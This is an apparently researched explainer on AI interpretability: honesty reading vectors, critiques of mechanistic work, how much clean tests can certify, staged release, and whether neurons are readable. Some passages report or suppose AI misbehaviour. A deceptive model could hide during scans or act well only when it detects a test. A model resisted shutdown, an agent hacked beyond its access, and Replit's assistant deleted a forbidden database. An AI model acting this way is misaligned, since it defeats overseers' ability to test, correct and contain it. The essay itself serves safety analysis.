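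Commenters on Park's essay made the same point about AI. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter thought the argument "proves much too much", because people are complex too, yet we predict them quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed with much of this. He said his main doubt was whether researchers could learn a system's intentions from its internals quickly enough.

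Running the model to test it also has a practical problem. The direct way to find out whether it would betray its developers when it had a real opportunity is to give it one, which could be dangerous. Park suggests using highly secure test facilities, like the laboratories for dangerous viruses, but a capable model might recognise that it was being tested.

### Reading many neurons at once

The critics' high-level approach still depends on large models being simple at some level of description. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the standard example from physics, in which the molecules in a room move chaotically but the pressure, volume and temperature of the air are related by a simple law. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this carries over to brains and, by extension, to trained networks. They point out that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them,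 whereas each neuron may be unique and reflect everything the system has learned. The same objection applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather, so only experiments can show whether the high-level approach works.

Hendrycks had already helped to run some. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, with Hendrycks as the last author, start from a concept such as honesty and look for a pattern across many neurons that goes with it. They leave aside which neurons connect to which. To find the pattern for honesty, they proceed as follows:

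1. They give the model many pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible, except that one asks for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one.
2. They record the activations in each case and subtract one set from the other.
3. They calculate the main direction along which these differences lie, which they call the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.
4. They score new text by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the vector and adding the results.

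A made-up case with two neurons shows how a direction can reveal something that neither neuron reveals alone. Suppose two honest answers give activations of (3, 1) and (5, 2), and their dishonest versions give (1, 2) and (3, 3). Neither neuron can separate the two kinds of answer, because the first neuron's activation is 3 for one honest and one dishonest answer, and the second's is 2 for one of each. Subtracting each dishonest version's activations from those of its honest version gives (2, −1) in both cases. With that difference as the reading vector, the honest answers score 5 and 8 and the dishonest ones 0 and 3, so a threshold of 4 separates them.

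Zou and colleagues used the same method, with prompts about truth, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared it with the standard way of scoring, which picks the answer the model finds most likely, and with simply asking the model how true each answer was. The last column gives the range over three sets of examples:

| Llama 2 chat model | Standard scoring | Asking the model | Reading vector |
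|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the truth internally while giving a false answer, and call this dishonesty. That term may be too strong, since a model that picks the most likely text may be repeating a popular mistake. Asking the largest model, without access to its internals, also produced almost three quarters of the best improvement.

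The same approach can steer a model as well as read it. Zou and colleagues used such methods to raise accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over standard scoring. Hendrycks and Hiscott report later uses, such as making models forget dangerous knowledge and resist attacks.

They also argue for this approach because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They think this shows that how the parts are organised matters far more than any one part. The finding does make circuits harder to study, for the same reason as self-repair. But a model with several mechanisms for the same job would behave the same way, and the finding doesn't show that none of those mechanisms is readable.

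Reading vectors also need checking. If the dishonest answers in the examples happen to be more hesitant, the vector may detect hesitation instead of dishonesty. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reading alone shows only a correlation. To show more, researchers should test whether strengthening or suppressing the pattern changes behaviour, whether removing it eliminates the ability, and whether restoring it brings the ability back. Gao and colleagues ask similar questions about circuits. Even a vector that passes these tests may miss a lie that the model produces in some other way. Researchers can check for this by tracing which computations use the vector's direction.

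The line between the two approaches is therefore not very sharp. Zou and colleagues themselves called for research in both directions in 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly argues that it is misleading at best to treat the study of mechanisms and the study of behaviour as opposites. One reader of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay described a study of a small Llama model trained on Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features that a sparse autoencoder found, 13 had almost no effect when removed, as the critics would expect. But some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature.

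### Segerie's challenge

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's objection applies to both. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he reviewed the ways interpretability might make AI safer and concluded that, whatever the goal, "it is probably better to do it without [interpretability]". He says he deliberately overstated his claims to provoke discussion.

One proposed goal of interpretability was to predict what future models will be able to do. Supporters cite induction heads, which appear suddenly during training, but Segerie replies that researchers could see the jump in ability by measuring the loss and asking the model to copy random sequences.

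Another plan was to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie objects that a feature is not dangerous by itself. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may be a threat, or it may just be good at recognising guns. He worries instead about broad abilities such as hacking.

He also cites Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. A factory cleaning robot has no plans for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plans for doing so. This is a serious problem for scans, but the model would also pass ordinary tests unless the testers created a convincing opportunity to seize power.

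Segerie prefers monitoring chains of thought, attacking models with hostile prompts, studying small models that deceive, and slowing AI development through regulation. He also thought interpretability attracted too many newcomers. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about it.

Later events partly support him. Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its chain of thought, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on transcripts. But his plan assumes that models will keep writing their important reasoning in readable language, and according to Lindsey, newer models do this less.

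### What the critics would need to show

Nobody can understand a whole large model in detail, and Nanda's team accepts this too. But the critics' conclusion also requires that the behaviours that matter for safety be spread so thinly that studying the parts, even with AI help, reveals nothing useful about them. It further requires that tests and high-level methods be reliable enough without any knowledge of mechanisms. The arguments from complexity, compression and irreducibility do not establish either condition.

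Dmitry Vaintrob's *against blanket arguments against interpretability* describes how the first condition could fail. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without knowing the arrangement of every crystal in the steel, because the small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few properties. If models have similar layers of organisation, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and perhaps only a few such behaviours are active at each token. A monitor could then check them with little compute. Vaintrob doesn't think this is more likely than not, but he finds it plausible enough to justify some fundamental research.

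Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice needs less support than their theory. They argue that funding should follow results and that safety plans should assume mechanistic interpretability will fail, but they don't ask everyone to stop working on it. Nanda's team also judges methods by results and tries simple ones first. A reading vector is a kind of probe, and adding it to a model's activations is steering, so developers following either side's advice would build many of the same monitors. But if a monitor failed and nobody knew why, Nanda's team would be willing to trace the mechanism if simpler methods didn't explain the failure, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would look for a better representation.

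## The case that good testing is enough

Amodei, Gao, Nanda and Hendrycks disagree about how to study models' internals, but they all think it is a problem that nobody understands those internals well. Other researchers dispute this, arguing that people can use a machine responsibly without knowing how it works if they test it properly and limit the harm it can do.

### Alchemy and steam engines

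In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was accepting an award at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for a paper written with Ben Recht. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that Rahimi meant researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly.

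Yann LeCun of Facebook replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that this was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but pointed out that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aircraft before aerodynamics. LeCun thinks this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complex ones only once they have practical importance.

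LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. Nobody could prove that training them would settle on a solution, although in practice it did. LeCun compared this to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He wrote that Rahimi should work on the theory if he was unhappy with it.

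The steam engine is a good answer to Rahimi. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824. In the meantime, mine owners could see whether an engine pumped out the water. The steam engine is a weaker answer to Amodei, who worries that nobody knows the mechanism of the particular model a company is about to release. Watt lacked a general theory, as Rahimi's colleagues did, but he knew what each valve and piston did because people had designed them.

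Steam engines are also easier to test than AI models. An 1852 US law required inspectors to test steamboat boilers every year at one and a half times their working pressure. A boiler that holds 150 pounds per square inch will almost certainly hold 100, so one test at high pressure covers all the lower pressures. A model, however, can pass a hard test and still fail an easier one. CLIP could recognise a vast range of pictures and still misidentify an apple because of a paper label.

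*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* mentions a less encouraging example when it compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. The Vigenère cipher had a reputation for being unbreakable for about 300 years, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863. People had tested the cipher by trying to read encrypted messages, but their failures showed only that they had not yet found the right attack. Chatbot safeguards, like ciphers and unlike boilers, have to withstand people who are trying to break them.

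### Drugs whose mechanism was unknown

Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors have often used drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but researchers didn't explain its main effect until 1971. LeCun made this comparison in a discussion recorded in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* (2023). He said the answer lies in testing and clinical trials "more than explainability", and that people trust a cab driver's brain without being able to explain it. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who prefer well-designed trials to explanations of black boxes when the medical stakes are high.

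A clinical trial doesn't need to explain how a drug works, because researchers assign the drug at random. If the treated patients do better by more than luck would explain, the drug probably helped. Companies could test an AI system for a specific job, such as reading scans, in the same way, but they often haven't. In the same discussion, the cardiologist Eric Topol deplored the lack of solid evidence for many AI programs that the US regulator had already cleared.

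The comparison with drugs fits general-purpose models less well. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1899, while companies keep replacing their models, and each new one would need its own trial. Doctors also prescribe a drug for particular conditions, but people use a chatbot for almost anything, so no trial could cover all its uses.

Physicists have also used Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate results using random numbers, even when the simulations were inscrutable in practice. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys compared early neural networks to such simulations. But the physicists could try their simulations on problems with known answers, and they had written the rules the simulations followed, which nobody did for language models.

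### The "fallacy of inscrutability"

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, made a similar argument in response to Amodei's essay. He told VentureBeat that interpretability was valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. In his view, reliability under real conditions is what matters, and many of the most effective safety methods, such as filtering a model's answers, don't involve looking inside it.

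Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people can understand a system through its purpose, design, inputs and outcomes, and that careful validation matters much more than a detailed mechanistic explanation. Kroll gives the example of a lending model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because they tend to have higher incomes. Reviewers should reject this model, since good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. They could find the problem without examining the model's internals, by changing only the clothes in some applications, but they would first have to suspect that clothes mattered.

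Kroll calls it "malpractice" to use a system that is inadequate for its purpose, so the argument does not excuse careless deployment. Engineers of safety-critical systems start from properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control always moves the aircraft's control surfaces. The builders of a general chatbot have no comparable list of everything it must always do. People also judge aircraft by more than their performance in use. Lawfare points out that the US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies, and that other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land.

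Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capability, or what it can do, from its power, which depends on the access people give it. Suppose a company uses the same model to draft replies to customers and to pay refunds. The model is equally capable in both jobs, but an employee can delete a bad draft before the customer sees it, while a mistaken refund costs the company money immediately. On this view, a company can control the danger by controlling the model's access, even if it doesn't understand how the model works.

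Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also of Princeton, set out the full position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades because organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Many safety researchers assume that a very capable system will inevitably gain power, and try to make its aims harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop it from gaining that power. The methods they suggest come from older engineering fields:

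- Least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges have done with automated trading since the Flash Crash of 2010.
- Reversible actions let people undo its mistakes.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that a piece of code meets its specification. Engineers already apply this to code that AI has written, so they can check the product without understanding the model that produced it.

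The Hugging Face incident shows the main weakness of this plan, which is that a model good at hacking can gain access nobody gave it and so turn its capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI isolated its agents badly and missed several warnings. But isolation would have to keep improving as models get better at hacking.

Kapoor's own research also suggests that AI would do poorly if judged by its reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from a 24-month period and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures was consistency, which is (2*p* − 1)² for a task on which an agent succeeds with probability *p*. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks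 not to give it. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has the same average success rate but scores only 0.36, and its users cannot predict when it will fail.

These models are older than the ones companies released in autumn 2026, so the figures may have improved. The results still show how much testers can learn about a system without reading its internals.

### Does scale make insight unnecessary?

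Some sceptics go further and doubt that human insight is much use in AI at all. They cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power later overtook them by a large margin. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about chess. Something similar happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

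If that is right, scaling might also outperform improvements based on interpretability. Potts replies that a design can benefit from analysis without having human knowledge built in. His example is how transformers keep track of word order. Engineers add a signal to each token to mark its position, and early models used absolute positions (first, second, third). If a model has learned a separate signal for each of 1,000 positions, it has none for the 1,001st. Researchers studied the weaknesses of this scheme and what models had learned, then devised more scalable schemes, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts thinks scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough.

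He admits that this was interpretability only "in a broad sense". The work shows that analysis can help engineers build better models, but it provides little evidence about whether reading circuits makes models safer.

Sutton's essay is about building capable systems, and the history it recounts doesn't show how to check whether they are safe. The builders of a chess program could measure its strength by counting its wins, so they didn't need to understand its play. Counting failures works for safety only if people notice the failures and can survive them. Sutton's remark about minds is more relevant, and resembles Lillicrap and Kording's argument that a network full of arbitrary facts has no short description. But Sutton's lesson could also guide interpretability research towards methods that use computing power well. Sparse autoencoders, for example, find millions of features through training,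 which no team could do by hand.

Potts also answers a milder view, that AI is an engineering discipline and should collect messy evidence now rather than pause to develop theories. He accepts that it may be reasonable to wait for theory, but says anyone who does should hope others are working on it. He compares dismissing theory altogether to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind. Analysis has also led to better engineering. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to, and used it to find a classifier among the best of its time.

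### What clean tests can certify

If a system fails with probability *p* on each input, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is why 10,000 clean tests still allow a failure rate of up to 0.03%.

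| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The same rule explains why drug trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, it could still affect one person in 1,000.

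Whether the bound is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A failure rate of 0.03% would be excellent for an app that suggests recipes. For aircraft, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to confirm that software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for ten billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see one failure.

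Finding and fixing bugs as they appear does not solve this problem, because the remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, removing bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

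Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. But Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". NASA concluded that engineers have to develop life-critical software as rigorously as they can, which means using formal methods. Since tests could not prove the software safe enough, engineers relied on knowing its design. They could do this because they had a specification and readable code, and nobody has either for the inner workings of a large model.

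Language models have one advantage over flight software, which is that engineers can run many short tests at once. A service that answers a billion messages a day answers three billion in three days. Someone still has to judge the answers, though. If an automatic grader wrongly reported just 0.1% of good answers as failures, three billion tests would produce about three million false alarms for people to check. A grader that missed real failures would be worse, because engineers wouldn't know the failures had happened.

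### When tests differ from use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Butler and Finelli say that life testing means running a system under its actual operating conditions. Suppose a chatbot passes 10,000 tests, all of them short conversations. If 1% of real conversations are long, and it fails in 5% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.05%, above the 0.03% limit that the tests seemed to establish.

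Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in extended conversations. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that Sydney's developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. The essay also describes a program sold by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Once testers discover a mismatch like this between tests and real use, they can correct it by collecting better samples.

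Better samples don't help if a system behaves differently because it is being tested. Boilers and tablets can't detect tests, but Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only then. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

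Models can recognise some tests too, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed, and nobody needs to program them to do it. This weakens the statistics, though it doesn't prove that models behave worse outside tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects 99% of them. If it passes 10,000 tests, only the 100 or so it didn't detect are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. That allows up to 30 million failures in a billion uses. In practice, testers don't know how many tests the model has detected, so they can't calculate a bound.

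Potts, who works on interpretability, would still rely mainly on testing for now. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would have large teams of people and AIs look for its weaknesses, and he would count on their findings. But he expects these tests to fail as models take on higher-stakes work and situations become more adversarial, so he would also invest in interpretability for the long term.

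### Limiting, staging and monitoring

People who doubt the tests can still use much of Kapoor and Narayanan's plan. Limits on a system's powers work regardless of its motives, as long as it can't get around them. If a customer-service model can't refund more than $50 at a time, 300,000 wrongful refunds cost at most $15 million, whether they result from confusion or deceit. But the surrounding software has to enforce the limit. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. It couldn't have done so if the software had denied it permission to delete anything.

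Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there will always be a temptation to let AI carry out larger tasks by itself. They expect the market to discourage this, because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation where the market falls short. But they also list steamboats among the industries in which companies cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs, which is a reason for caution about relying on the market.

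Staged release avoids part of the sampling problem, because each stage provides evidence from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable in less critical jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible would never reach a position of power. They point to self-driving cars, which developers have improved over two decades by gradually moving them into more realistic conditions.

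Testing systems in minor jobs before giving them major ones should catch those that misunderstand instructions or lack common sense. It is less effective against a model that behaves well in minor jobs because it is waiting for a major one. Such a model would pass every early stage, and the first real evidence against it could come when it was already able to do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", to be dealt with during development and use, and expect AI to help detect it.

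Staged release also gives defenders less time than it once might have. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing before release can give defenders more time to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations first. But open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so Kapoor and Narayanan consider such programs important but insufficient. They put more weight on resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, power grids and other targets to withstand attacks from any source.

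Monitoring systems in use deals most directly with the gap between tests and reality. Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and watching how people use chatbots has revealed harms that tests hadn't shown. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that AI companions and the delusions linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Monitoring works well for harms that are visible and reversible. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, a monitor has to recognise it before the model acts, perhaps from text that gives no sign of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list the ability to examine a system's internals among the advantages its defenders have, and add that the value of this ability depends partly on how much people invest in interpretability.

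## Are larger models harder to interpret?

A larger model has more parts, so a complete account of it would take longer to write. Each part might also become harder to read as models grow, perhaps because it serves more unrelated functions. Researchers would then fall further behind with every new model, even if they worked faster each year. For a long time, much of the field believed that individual neurons in language models were nearly unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, whose work had helped establish that belief, published an essay arguing that he and others had misread the evidence.

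### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early interpretability research relied heavily on InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. Researchers could interpret many neurons in its early layers, such as those that detect curves, but the later layers looked more and more chaotic. One neuron in a later layer responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to explain such mixtures, and they published it the following year in *Zoom In*. The model had a feature for cars, which appeared to spread over a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata writes that they thought the model was storing "car" as a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could read it back out. They used this example to introduce superposition.

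Two results from 2023 made language models look even harder to interpret. Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically, and by its most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Many researchers concluded that they had to untangle a model's activations before they could study them, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

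None of this showed that size was the problem. Anthropic's model had a single layer, and InceptionV1 was tiny by today's standards. If superposition was the cause, these models were hard to read because they had more features than neurons. A larger model would have more neurons but would probably also learn more features, so it could be easier or harder to read.

### Two famous examples, reread

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, his colleague Mark Bissell (2025) presented Ember, one of these tools, to engineers and described how the Japanese company Rakuten detects personal information in several languages. Goodfire benefits if people believe that networks are readable, so checks by other groups matter more than usual here.

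Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, according to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay in the Chinese technology press. Round things, such as wheels and balls, have the opposite effect.

According to Cammarata, earlier researchers missed this because their method produced misleading images. They used a program to generate the image that activated a neuron most strongly. InceptionV1 had learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, so the program added whiskers and fur even when they had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's team constrained the program to stay close to the activation patterns that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron most.

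The supposed dog neurons turned out to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. A car seen from the front activates them, and the signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata says that nothing in the model uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit with the same structure. If he is right, the original example of superposition doesn't show superposition. Other examples could exist unnoticed, since much of the field stopped studying neurons directly.

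But "V shape" is a loose description, and people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The description has to fit what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it, which makes it harder to get right by luck. A better test would be whether the description predicts the neuron's response to pictures that nobody used in writing it.

### More room and less room

Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy later layers to faults in its architecture. Engineers have since changed the architecture of image models to help deep layers learn, and he found that these changes also make the layers easier to interpret. When the model's size and training data were kept the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable. Leiphone reports that the earlier estimate was about 5%.

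He then trained versions of the corrected model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron that covers many kinds of car, while a larger version has several neurons that each cover a particular kind. Increasing the model's size made its neurons more specific, which is the opposite of what we would expect if size itself caused the confusion. However, these models only sort pictures into categories, and even the largest does far less than a language model.

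In another experiment, described by Leiphone, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. The model has no path around this layer, so all information about an image has to pass through those 10 neurons. Each neuron ended up covering a broader group of related features, rather than the jumble of unrelated ones that the superposition hypothesis suggests. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

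The tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues did the opposite, storing five features in two dimensions when each feature was usually absent. Both results can be right because the models had different tasks. Elhage's team trained its networks to reproduce unrelated features separately, so there was no sensible way to merge them. An image model only has to name the object in the picture, and can often do so without knowing the exact angle of each curve. A language model may fall somewhere in between, since it can treat many synonyms alike but cannot merge two people's birthdays without getting one wrong.

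Image models do not always have readable neurons, either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with its principal components, the main directions along which its activations vary. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. AlexNet lacks the later improvements that Cammarata credits, so this doesn't refute him, but it does mean that readable neurons depend on how engineers build a model.

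### What neurons do in language models

Neurons in recent language models multiply two numbers together, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two ends a neuron's poles and studies them separately, because the model can use each for a different purpose. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that:

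- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood

He reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He attributes the large difference from 1.7% to better tools and more modern models.

The new figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A strict judge would call that several jobs. Cammarata explains most such cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who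 saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

Knowing the history makes such a neuron less mysterious, but predicting when it will be active still requires knowing every branch. A label that mentioned only "iy" would miss "do it yourself". Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough indication and included it partly because early reviewers were confused without a number.

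Goodfire published firmer measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

The team first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. The team calls the effect modest. By the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a model with 30% fewer parameters would have about the same increase in loss, so the weak activations do contribute something.

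They next studied each neuron's role by tracing, across many contexts, which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

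Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description stood in for the neuron, token by token, where its activation was high. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that any such repair could achieve.
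- A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is hard to pass with a badly wrong description, but the 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages where it fires and for passages where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would also wrongly pick about 5,000 others.

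### Checks from outside Goodfire

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view by studying what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model, fires after two unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

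Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Unlike Cammarata's 90%, this figure counts moments rather than neurons, so it would miss a neuron that did unrelated things at different times.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which makes it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. Facts were harder to trace because researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong. But most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a reader could make sense of their individual contributions. Neurons are not always the best tool in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained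 for the purpose.

Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora and colleagues had used their finding that neurons are sparse units to build a method for tracing circuits through them. *NeuronScope (2026)*, by contrast, treats many neurons in three open-weight models as polysemantic. When it split a neuron's activity into several meanings, its descriptions matched the neurons' activations better than those from existing methods. This conflicts less with Goodfire's results than it might seem to, because a neuron with one dominant mode and two minor ones also needs three descriptions to predict all of its activity.

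### What remains of superposition

Polysemantic neurons and superposition can each occur without the other, although researchers often treat such neurons as proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways for a neuron to respond to several things without superposition. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. A model might also represent something in a form other than a direction, or build it from a combination of parts without having a separate feature for it.

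Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles and there are as many neurons as features, so the model can recover each feature exactly. A researcher could rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get units that each respond to one feature.

A model can also have superposition outside its neurons. A transformer's layers pass information through a shared channel called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in that stream but not in the neurons of well-trained models. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream also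 needs the extra capacity more, since every layer writes to it while each layer has its own neurons. Linsefors adds that a method for splitting a model's parameters into working components found fewer components than neurons in these layers.

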